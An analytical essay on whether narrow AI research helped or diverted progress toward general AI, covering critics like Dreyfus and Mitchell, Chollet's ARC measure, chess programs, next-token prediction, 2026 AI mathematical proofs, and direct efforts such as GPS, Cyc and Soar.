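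The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s and later became one of its best-known critics. In 1960 he discussed the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. A reader knows this pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a program all the knowledge of this kind it would need. He thought AI researchers were too quick to treat a limited success as the first step toward a complete one, and called this the "first-step fallacy".

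Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s on, took up the term "first step fallacy". *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) compares the researchers to a climber who gets up a hill and concludes that he will reach the sky if he keeps climbing. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like counting the first monkey to climb a tree as progress toward a moon landing. The climber and the monkey both gain some height, but the mistake is to assume that the same approach will cover the remaining distance.

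In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) listed four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. The first was that progress on narrow tasks is progress toward general intelligence. Her examples were Deep Blue, Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people had called steps toward something much bigger. Like Dreyfus, she thought the unexpected obstacle was always common sense.

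Mitchell also had a technical reason for doubt, which was that neural networks are prone to shortcut learning, in which they pick up statistical patterns that happen to give the right answers in the training data. A network might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, score very well on a test of similar photographs, and then miss a cow on a beach.

The argument is right that early success proves little about later success, but early success isn't evidence of failure either. Dreyfus claimed more than the argument supports when he wrote that there was no reason to think AI was even possible. Some early successes do lead to further progress, and one way to tell which is to check whether finishing one task makes the next one easier. Learning to climb trees doesn't make it easier to build a rocket, but learning Spanish makes Italian much easier to learn.

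### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and defined intelligence as that efficiency. He argued that engineers can give a system almost any level of skill at one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A high score may therefore reflect the engineers' work more than the system's intelligence.

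Chollet's full formula averages over many tasks, but the core of it is a ratio:

intelligence ∝ generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when a system's past gives it little guidance about the situations it now has to handle. Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game with a difficulty of 6, but one needed 2 units of built-in knowledge and practice and the other needed 600. Dividing the difficulty by those units gives 3 and 0.01, so by this measure the first system is 300 times as intelligent at this game. Chollet defined the units by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of information. Nobody can calculate that exactly for a real system, so any practical test has to use a substitute.

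In the original version of Chollet's own tests, the ARC puzzles, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. The version described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses unfamiliar game-like environments and counts the moves a system needs to solve one the first time it encounters it. A system beats the test if it needs no more moves than people do, on average. GPT-6 Astra's best score was close to the maximum.

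Counting moves leaves out what a system learned before the game began. A language model's training text belongs in the denominator of Chollet's ratio, so omitting it makes the model look more efficient than it is. Systems also differ greatly in how much computing they use. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

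Other critics question Chollet's definition of intelligence or the ARC puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Both criticisms seem fair, but the second premise depends only on Chollet's more modest claim that a high score on one task is not, by itself, evidence of ability at others.

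### Chess as a sport

McCarthy had wanted chess to be AI's fruit fly. In a draft, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had turned into a sport and a business. His *AI as Sport* (1997), published in *Science* a month after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, explains why chess had not served the purpose he wanted. It compares computer chess to what genetics might have become if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science, but mainly they would have "very fast fruit flies".

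McCarthy's evidence was a list of things that human players do and that programs would also have to do on harder problems:

- People examine only the promising moves. Early programs did this as well, but they sometimes threw out a good move. Around 1969, programmers found that computers had become fast enough to examine every move and play better.
- People who have seen why a move fails reject similar moves in similar positions. An early Soviet program could do this. Later ones rejected the same moves millions of times over.
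- People divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and then consider how the parts affect each other. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but a program that treated the whole board as one problem could not look far ahead.

This is an unusually precise version of the diversion claim. For a while, programmers who wanted to win tournaments and scientists who wanted to understand thinking needed the same ideas. Once computers were fast enough, programmers could win without those ideas, and most of them kept working on winning rather than on understanding thinking.

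McCarthy saw value in some chess research. He praised Barbara Liskov's work showing that the advice in chess books about certain endings is a way of comparing two positions to see which is better, rather than a procedure to follow. He thought such comparisons were important to human intelligence in general. But he found this kind of research hard to fund. In the 1970s he persuaded a manager at DARPA that a student's program for finding checkmates would help computers recognise complex patterns, but the manager asked that the student not mention the agency's support.

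### What carried over from Deep Blue and AlphaZero

Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, an earlier version of Deep Blue, in 1989. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) recounts how its team spent the next seven years preparing for a return match, which took place in 1996. The finished machine used special chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. These chips and the formula for scoring positions were useful only for chess, but the rest of Deep Blue was a parallel computer of a kind that IBM already sold for other purposes.

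In 1996, Drew McDermott, who had chaired the 1984 panel on the AI winter, told his students that computers would not challenge the best chess players for many years. He admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997). He was bothered by the machine's narrowness, not by its reliance on fast calculation. It could win a game but couldn't recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up.

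So Deep Blue fits the second premise very well, but AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, fits it less well. It started with only the rules of a game and played against itself, at first making random moves. From the results, a neural network learned to estimate which moves were promising and who was likely to win, and the program mostly searched the promising moves. DeepMind used the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), and AlphaZero beat a leading program at each.

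In chess, AlphaZero looked at about 60,000 positions a second, roughly a thousandth as many as its opponent. The first idea on McCarthy's list had come back through Go, where he had said programs could not do without it. He was less successful with his third idea, that Go programs must divide the board into parts. AlphaZero's designers gave the program no procedure for doing so, though its network may have learned something equivalent.

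Kasparov wrote in 2018 that a phone app could by then be stronger than Deep Blue, but that AlphaZero showed chess was still useful as a laboratory for studying thought. AlphaZero's method worked for different games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and the chess network could not play Go, or even chess on a wider board.

AlphaZero also learned slowly by human standards. It played 44 million games of chess against itself, while someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. In Chollet's terms, its makers had "bought" its skill, but with practice instead of human knowledge.

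### Narrow tasks, narrow objectives and narrow uses

People who call a system narrow may be talking about its task, its training objective or its use. A task is narrow if it covers a limited set of problems, as chess does. A training objective is narrow if training is meant to improve only one quantity, such as the share of games won. A use is narrow if a particular customer does only one thing with the system, such as a bank that uses a language model only to sort complaints.

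Confusing a model's training objective or its uses with the range of tasks it can do leads to bad arguments on both sides. Critics who say that a language model "only predicts the next word" are describing its training objective. To show that the model is narrow, they would have to show that it can do only a small range of tasks. A bank's use of the model to sort complaints doesn't show this either, because the same model could be helping another customer write software. But a company cannot prove that its model is general by listing many customers, because they may all be using it to sort complaints.

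### How next-token prediction works

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that really came next and calculates a loss, which is lower when the prediction was better:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it based on all the earlier tokens. A token adds nothing to the loss when *p* is 1 and a great deal when *p* is close to 0.

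Suppose, for example, that the training text contains Bar-Hillel's story about the toy box with a French translation, in which the box is "dans le parc". *Parc* is a French word for a playpen, and *stylo* is a writing pen. The probabilities in the table, from before and after further training, are invented. Each word counts as one token, and logarithms are to base 2.

| Next token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
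|---|---|---|---|---|
| dans | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| le | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| parc | 1/16 | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 7 | | 4 |

At first the model gives *stylo* a higher probability than *parc*, since *stylo* is the more common translation of "pen", so the loss on *parc* is high. The computer adjusts the weights a little to make *parc* more likely here, and does the same for trillions of other tokens. Memorising this sentence would help with almost nothing else, but weights that reflect how big boxes are, or where small children keep their toys, will also reduce the loss on many other texts.

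### How a narrow objective produced broad ability

The same process explains how a model can get good at many things when its training has only one objective:

1. Varied text rewards varied knowledge. To predict what follows "37 + 45 =", it helps to be able to add. Predicting the next line of a program requires the rules of the programming language. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, liked the example of a detective story in which the next word is the name of the murderer.
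2. One set of weights has to serve for all of this text, and there is far too much of it to memorise. A pattern that helps in a million places lowers the loss more than a fact that helps in one, so training favours the pattern.
3. People describe tasks in text. After several English sentences, each with its French translation, the likeliest continuation of another English sentence is its translation. A good predictor can therefore translate on request. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a few examples in the request were often enough, without any change to the weights.
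4. Developers train the model further. They reward it for answers that people prefer and, especially in mathematics and programming, for answers that a computer can check.

The variety of the text matters more here than the objective. If developers train the same kind of network with the same objective on only records of chess games, they get a program that suggests chess moves. The objective also doesn't guarantee which abilities will appear, and researchers have mostly discovered them by testing finished models. Because of the fourth step, nobody can attribute everything current models do to prediction alone.

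Narrow applications played a large part in this history. For decades, speech recognition programs used simple language models to choose between phrases that sound alike. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. Neither a speech recogniser nor a translation program could have grown into general AI, but the techniques carried over. GPT-3 is the weakest of Mitchell's three examples, because developers reached today's models by enlarging and retraining systems much like it.

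### Specialised and general systems at the Mathematical Olympiad

Mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison because specialised and general systems have tried the same kind of problem. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth 42 points in total. Contestants attempt three problems in each of two sessions, which last four and a half hours each.

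In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems had together solved four of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. AlphaProof solved the other three by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the systems needed up to three days for one problem.

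AlphaProof learned by trying to prove a huge number of statements, using a version of AlphaZero's method in which proof steps replace game moves. A method from narrow game-playing programs therefore carried over to mathematics, though it needed a lot of new engineering, including a language model that translated about a million practice problems into Lean.

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 points, enough for gold, from general language models. The models read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general advice about Olympiad problems, so its preparation was partly specialised. OpenAI said it had not built its model for the contest. Both models failed on the sixth problem.

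### The proofs of autumn 2026

By 2026, language models had moved from contest problems to research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the change to May, when an OpenAI model resolved a question by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. Much bigger results followed in the autumn, but how much people guided the models varied widely.

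| Result | Model | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the motion of fluids (September) | Unreleased OpenAI model, running as a team of agents | Chose the problem after hearing that somebody had solved it |
| Hundreds of results, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis (October) | Unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the problems and usually wrote one prompt for each |
| Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers (November) | Anthropic's Claude | Guided the model for months |

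*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a proof that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, quotes the company's account of how it found the proof. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that two famous problems had been solved, and they set agents to work on every open problem with a million-dollar Millennium Prize. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first one started.

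Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from AI. They put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster says OpenAI told him its model had not looked up users' data, but that the company did not answer when he asked whether it had trained the model on their Codex sessions. If it had, the proof would be weaker evidence that the model can find such an idea by itself, but still strong evidence that agents can finish a very hard proof without a person directing each step.

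The October release is better evidence of breadth. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to "an internal frontier model", and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI published results on 372. The company counted 63% of these as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

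The solved problems came from most of the broad areas of mathematics. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to tell how many hints the other prompts contained.

The most important of these results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis from which most of the same consequences follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but the model found hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques went into the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Experts had known these ideas for years without combining them, which is a reason not to dismiss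 the proof as mere recombination.

Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis involved far more human guidance. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he had been trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". One of Claude's suggestions was to link an enormous number of copies of a certain construction, about √*X* for a sum with *X* terms, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

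*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know that much of the subject, so a model that has read nearly all of it has an advantage.

The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checking all 175,187 files on university computers without finding an error. Checks like this largely answer Mitchell's worry about shortcuts, at least in mathematics. A model can pass a multiple-choice test by exploiting patterns in the answers, but the training data contained no answer to the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

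### How general were the models?

Claude is clearly a general model, which people also use for programming and office work. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's results is harder to judge.

OpenAI's phrase "frontier model" normally means a general language model, but few outsiders have been able to test this one on anything else. It may also have had an unusual amount of training in mathematics. If so, its success would show that one system can have many skills, but would be weaker evidence that skill in one field carries over to another.

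Translating proofs into Lean is a clearer case, because a product sold to the public did some of it. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. Two years earlier, people had to translate six Olympiad problems by hand before AlphaProof could start. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, reports that a team of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days in September, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

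Lean is a narrow program that checks proofs but cannot find them. The general models became much more reliable by using it. Nilsson expected general systems to use specialised tools in this way. Narrow work supplied the tool, but combining more tools like it would never have produced a general model such as Claude.

Some of the best evidence from outside mathematics comes from amateurs. AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) that people using general models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers online, said that most of those on the list had been solved since mid-September. Breaking a cipher like this may take statistics, knowledge of old spelling and some idea of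 what a general's correspondents were likely to write about.

In deciphering, as in proving theorems, people can recognise a right answer when they see one. Williams wonders whether the ability behind the Riemann proof extends much beyond mathematics and programming, and imagines models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. A good wedding plan depends on what the couple and their families want, and no program can certify that a plan is correct.

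### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. One of his arguments is that if each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. At a 1% error rate, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

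By LeCun's reasoning, a correct proof of 17 million lines should be impossible. The formula fails because models can notice a mistake and try another approach, and Lean rejects every bad step. His argument is still a useful warning about long tasks whose steps aren't checked, since an early mistake may go unnoticed and spoil everything after it.

### What the AAAI survey asked

Sceptics often cite a survey in a March 2025 panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the scientific society that hosted the 1984 panel. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and just over half were from North America.

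This is good evidence that most academic researchers did not expect larger versions of the existing systems to be enough for general AI, but much weaker evidence that they thought language models could not lead to it. Someone who expected general AI to be a language model with a better memory could also have answered "very unlikely". The proofs of 2026 do not show that the 76% were wrong, because developers had also changed how they trained and ran their models, and a model can prove theorems without being general AI.

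### Learning after training

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. He said that they imitate what people say, have no goal in the world by which to tell whether they are right, and don't learn from experience once they are in use.

His point about imitation looks weaker now. Rewarding a model for correct answers during training gives it something like a goal, and no one had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to imitate.

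The objection about learning is stronger. Developers normally don't change a model's weights once it is in use, so a model that has spent months on a proof starts its next project with the same weights, plus any notes its users or their software have kept. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term memories. This gap matters because general AI, as defined at the start, has to be able to learn tasks it was not built for.

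Notes can make up for some of a model's lack of lasting memory. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software kept its earlier reasoning. But the games in that benchmark are short, and notes are probably not enough for a model to become very good at a job, just as they wouldn't be for a new employee who had to reread a diary every morning to remember earlier work.

Sutskever, who left OpenAI and started his own company, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests. He said that another student, who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, will probably have the better career. The second student would also score higher on Chollet's ratio, having gained nearly as much skill from far less practice.

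Models need far more training data than people do. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, while a thirteen-year-old has heard something like 100 million words. The results of 2026 show that models can do more, but they do not answer this objection because they do not show that models can learn from less data. How much this matters depends on the field. There is plenty of text about number theory, but a company's own way of doing things may not be written down anywhere.

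### Physical skill

LeCun's other main argument is that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. He would rather build systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. The proofs of 2026 have no bearing on this argument, because finding them required no contact with physical objects.

The roboticist Hans Moravec would also have expected these successes. Mitchell quotes him as writing that it is comparatively easy to give computers an adult's performance on intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. A clumsy machine could still count as general AI, since the definition covers only intellectual tasks. But many of those tasks, such as working out why a machine has jammed or how to get a sofa up a staircase, depend on knowing how objects behave. A robot that could run errands in an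 ordinary office for a year, as Nilsson proposed in 1996, would therefore answer LeCun's objection much better than proving another theorem would.

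## What happened when researchers worked on general intelligence directly

The complaint's third premise is that researchers would have achieved more by working directly on general intelligence. A few groups did work on it directly, some for decades.

### The General Problem Solver

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the first version of the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. They wanted a single program that could work on problems in any subject once somebody had supplied the facts about that subject. According to University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program had three parts:

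- the possible states of a problem, including the start and the goal, and the operators that change one state into another
- a procedure for finding differences between states
- a table showing which operators might reduce which differences

GPS used these in a method called means-ends analysis. It looked for the most important difference between the current state and the goal, and chose an operator that would reduce it. If something blocked that operator, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

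The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three disks are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to the rightmost peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

1. The most important difference is that the large disk is on the wrong peg. The program can't move it yet, because the other two are on top of it.
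2. The new goal is to get the medium disk onto the middle peg, but the small disk is on top of that.
3. The program moves the small disk to the right peg, which is allowed, and then the medium disk to the middle peg.
4. The small disk now occupies the peg where the large disk has to go. The program puts it on the medium disk and moves the large disk to the right peg.
5. The medium disk is now the most important difference. The program moves the small disk to the left peg, the medium disk to the right peg and the small disk on top of it.

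That takes seven moves, the fewest possible, with no blind search. But it works this well only because somebody told the program that large disks matter more than small ones. If the program had ranked the small disk first, it would have moved that disk to the target peg immediately and then had to keep moving it out of the way.

Newell, Shaw and Simon also described a man who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car reduces, but his car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he can telephone to ask for one. This reasoning has the same form as the puzzle, but GPS would have needed table entries for cars, batteries, repair shops and telephones to do it, and nobody could tell in advance which everyday facts the next problem would require.

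George Ernst and Newell eventually got GPS to work on eleven kinds of task, from puzzles to simple calculus, though usually on only an example or two of each. A person had to write a new description for every kind. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) examined how one program could store such different problems. A form flexible enough to express all of them made it harder for the program to compare states and find the useful differences. Where the table gave little guidance, GPS also faced the same combinatorial explosion as any other search program.

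The General Problem Solver (GPS) contributed a useful technique, means-ends analysis, which the planning program for the robot Shakey used. But GPS was general mainly in its method, and people still had to do much of the thinking for each new problem before the program could start.

Newell (1983) wrote in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* that AI proceeds largely by tackling one task after another, crudely at first and then with gradual refinements. He thought one could also sort the field's work by the functions an intelligent system needs, such as representing a problem or recognising something. If so, a program for one task may also be progress on a general function, and direct and indirect work are less distinct than the third premise suggests.

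### Why Lenat put common sense before learning

Douglas Lenat spent longer than almost anyone on the everyday facts that GPS lacked. He first built programs meant to make discoveries. His 1976 doctoral project, AM, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at prime numbers and a famous conjecture about them, then stopped finding interesting new concepts.

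Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent rules of thumb. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a tournament in which players designed fleets of imaginary spaceships. It made the fleets symmetrical because symmetry had been useful when it designed computer chips, so a finding from one task carried over to another. But Lenat gave the program only 40% of the credit for the win, and it too eventually stopped producing new ideas. He concluded that people don't get stuck this way because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of common-sense knowledge.

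In 1984 Lenat left Stanford to build a stock of everyday knowledge by hand, in a project called Cyc. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explains why he didn't start with a program that could learn for itself. Like Bar-Hillel, he thought a program needs everyday knowledge before it can understand text. Japanese, for example, has different words for cold and hot water, so translating a story about someone making tea requires knowing what a kettle does. Lenat thought learning also requires prior knowledge, because it "occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". His solution was to write roughly a million rules first, which he called priming the pump. He expected the system to then be able to gather further knowledge by reading and learning.

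Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. Lenat planned to write that knowledge as statements of logic and combine them to reach conclusions. Wolfram called this a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised.

### How Cyc stores knowledge and uses it

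Cyc's staff wrote down things that are too obvious for an encyclopedia. Half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Another of Lenat's examples is that you have to be awake to eat. In a simplified version of Cyc's notation, with a made-up lunch, that rule and two facts look like this:

```
(isa Lunch12 EatingEvent)
(performedBy Lunch12 Ada)
(implies (and (isa ?E EatingEvent) (performedBy ?E ?X))
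         (awakeDuring ?X ?E))
```

The first two lines record that Lunch12 was a meal and that Ada ate it. The rest is the rule, in which ?E can stand for any event and ?X for anyone. Suppose a user asks whether Ada was awake during Lunch12:

1. The program looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question. This one does if ?X is Ada and ?E is Lunch12.
2. It puts those names into the rule's two conditions and checks whether they hold.
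3. Both are already stored as facts, so the answer is yes, and the program can print the steps as an explanation.

The lunch has its own name so that people can later add facts about it, such as when and where it took place, without rewriting the existing ones.

Most everyday rules have exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can't see either. Cyc therefore treats each assertion as true by default and only within a stated context, and it compares arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat's team had first given every assertion a numerical degree of certainty. The numbers became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules.

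A good general rule can replace many specific ones. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, so writing a rule for every pair, such as "surgeons are rarely masons", would have taken about a million rules. The staff instead wrote one rule that treats two occupations as more or less separate unless one is a type of the other.

Getting Cyc to draw conclusions quickly was harder. A program that could reason about anything in Cyc was too slow for most questions, so the staff kept adding faster programs for particular kinds of question, eventually more than 1,100. By 2007 they had noticed that Cyc ran faster with its most general reasoning program turned off, and in 2010 they turned it off permanently. Like GPS, Cyc became more useful when people replaced general reasoning with methods designed for particular problems.

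### Lenat's forecasts and what came of them

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | By 1993, staff would have entered 30,000 encyclopedia articles | The team decided to enter what encyclopedias leave out instead |
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc | Few people ever used it |
| 1990 | By 1995, Cyc would contain enough to start learning largely by reading | In 2023, people still checked each new assertion by hand |
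| 1995 | Language understanding and machine learning were likely to do very well in the next ten years | In 2006, only about half the sentences that software translated for Cyc were correct |

Lenat was sometimes less confident than the table suggests. In 1995 he wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success". But by 1995 Cyc had its million hand-written rules, and he thought it was close to being able to start learning.

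According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), the project eventually reached 30 million rules, after 40 years, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is thirty times what Lenat had in 1995, so a shortage of rules is a poor explanation for why Cyc never started learning on its own. The main obstacle was ordinary language. Lenat had expected that enough common sense would make reading possible, but Cyc still could not read well enough to add to its knowledge without help.

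Meanwhile, other researchers were getting programs to learn common sense from text. Lenat had used the sentences "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "... because they advocated violence" to show that a reader needs background knowledge to tell who "they" are. He wrote that statistics about words "do not resolve such questions". In 2023 GPT-4, which was trained on text and had no hand-written rules about police, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large collection of similar questions. The sentences do require background knowledge, as Lenat said, but people did not have to enter it by hand first.

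### Was Cyc a failure?

Liu calls the essay an obituary for Cyc and concludes that the system has not reached "intellectual maturity" and may never do so. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and says that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who worked with Lenat on his last paper, wrote after Lenat's death in 2023 that Cyc was neither a success nor a failure but a "ground-breaking, clarion experiment that never fully gelled". He noted that Cycorp was still in business after four decades, which very few AI companies can match. He thought Lenat had picked the right problem, though the field would need a different solution. He also quoted Ken Forbus, an AI researcher at Northwestern University, who credited Cyc with the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could capture significant portions of common sense.

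The two verdicts overlap, because Marcus agrees that Lenat did not fully succeed. Liu's is the more relevant test of the third premise, since Lenat had defined success as a system that learned for itself, and he didn't get one. Cycorp's survival shows that customers found Cyc useful, but XCON's customers at DEC found it useful too. Marcus thought the problem remained unsolved mainly because language models still made silly mistakes, and in 2023 he could show one that Google's chatbot had made that morning. That evidence is much weaker now. Forbus's point has held up better, though outsiders have never had much evidence to judge it by, since Cycorp published no systematic evaluation and Cyc did not take part in public benchmarks.

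The Cyc project also ended up doing the kind of applied work that critics complain about. A consortium of American companies paid for its first ten years. After that, Cycorp had to earn its own revenue, about half of it from US government agencies. In a rare attempt to quantify the diversion, Lenat estimated in 2005 that maybe half of the money paid for work that moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

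In 2016 Doug Lenat declared the general part of Cyc largely finished. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a new company, Lucid, was selling Cyc's abilities to businesses. It was helping the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies and working with banks to detect insider trading. In one possible case, Cyc worked out that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat side by side.

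This is a common-sense inference, but each customer also needed new rules, which Lucid's staff got by interviewing specialists and reading the company's documents. The makers of expert systems had worked in a similar way. Lenat later said that the Cleveland project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer questions were already in the system. If this is right, the broad knowledge saved work, but Cyc still couldn't learn a new field without people entering the knowledge.

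Commercial work can't be the main reason Cyc failed as general AI, because Lenat missed his first forecasts during a decade of secure funding, before he needed customers.

### Soar and the AGI conferences

Other researchers thought a general system needed the right overall design more than a huge store of facts. They built cognitive architectures, which are programs with a fixed arrangement of memory, decision-making and learning meant to work for every task. The best known is Soar, which Newell started in the early 1980s with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom.

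When the program Soar has no rule for what to do next, it treats this as a new problem, works on it separately, and saves the result as a new rule so that it won't get stuck in the same place again. Ruiz and Newell (1989), in *Tower-Noticing Triggers Strategy-Change in the Tower of Hanoi*, used Soar to explain how people learn the Tower of Hanoi, a disk puzzle. People start with guided trial and error, and some later find the best general strategy, treating a stack of smaller disks as a tower to be moved out of the way. Two of the people in the study found this strategy because they noticed the smaller towers, while one did not notice them and did not find it.

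This was useful psychology, and Soar learned in a way that GPS could not. But when Soar flew simulated aircraft in a large American military exercise in 1997, it used more than 5,000 rules, most of which people had written for that purpose. Although Soar's designers had built a general mechanism, it needed as much specialised knowledge as an expert system.

Researchers who wanted to work openly on general AI began holding yearly AGI conferences in 2008. The conferences gave them somewhere to publish, but in 2012 Adams and colleagues complained that there was still little agreement on what to build. None of the designs presented there in those years grew into a system as general as GPT-3. The research groups were small and had very little money, so their results are weak evidence about what a large direct effort would have done. But the idea of general AI as a practical goal spread, partly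 through Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. They said its mission was to "solve intelligence". OpenAI's founders wrote about human-level AI when they announced the organisation in 2015. Its 2018 charter made AGI the explicit goal and defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

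DeepMind's first well-known program learned to play Atari video games from the score and the picture on the screen. By 2015 the company had trained it separately on 49 games without changing its design or settings, and on 29 of them it scored more than three quarters as well as a professional games tester. Each game was a narrow task, but DeepMind used the games to test whether its method was general, as McCarthy had wanted researchers to do with chess.

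OpenAI tried several approaches. It trained a team of programs that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. It also trained language models, starting with the first GPT in 2018, which soon became much more general than its other systems. By 2021 it had closed its robotics group. The founders had not known in advance which approach would succeed, but their aim of building general intelligence gave them a reason to keep looking for one that did more than win games.

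Products paid for more and more of this research. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and funded it with advertising revenue. OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022, by which time its most general model was also its product.
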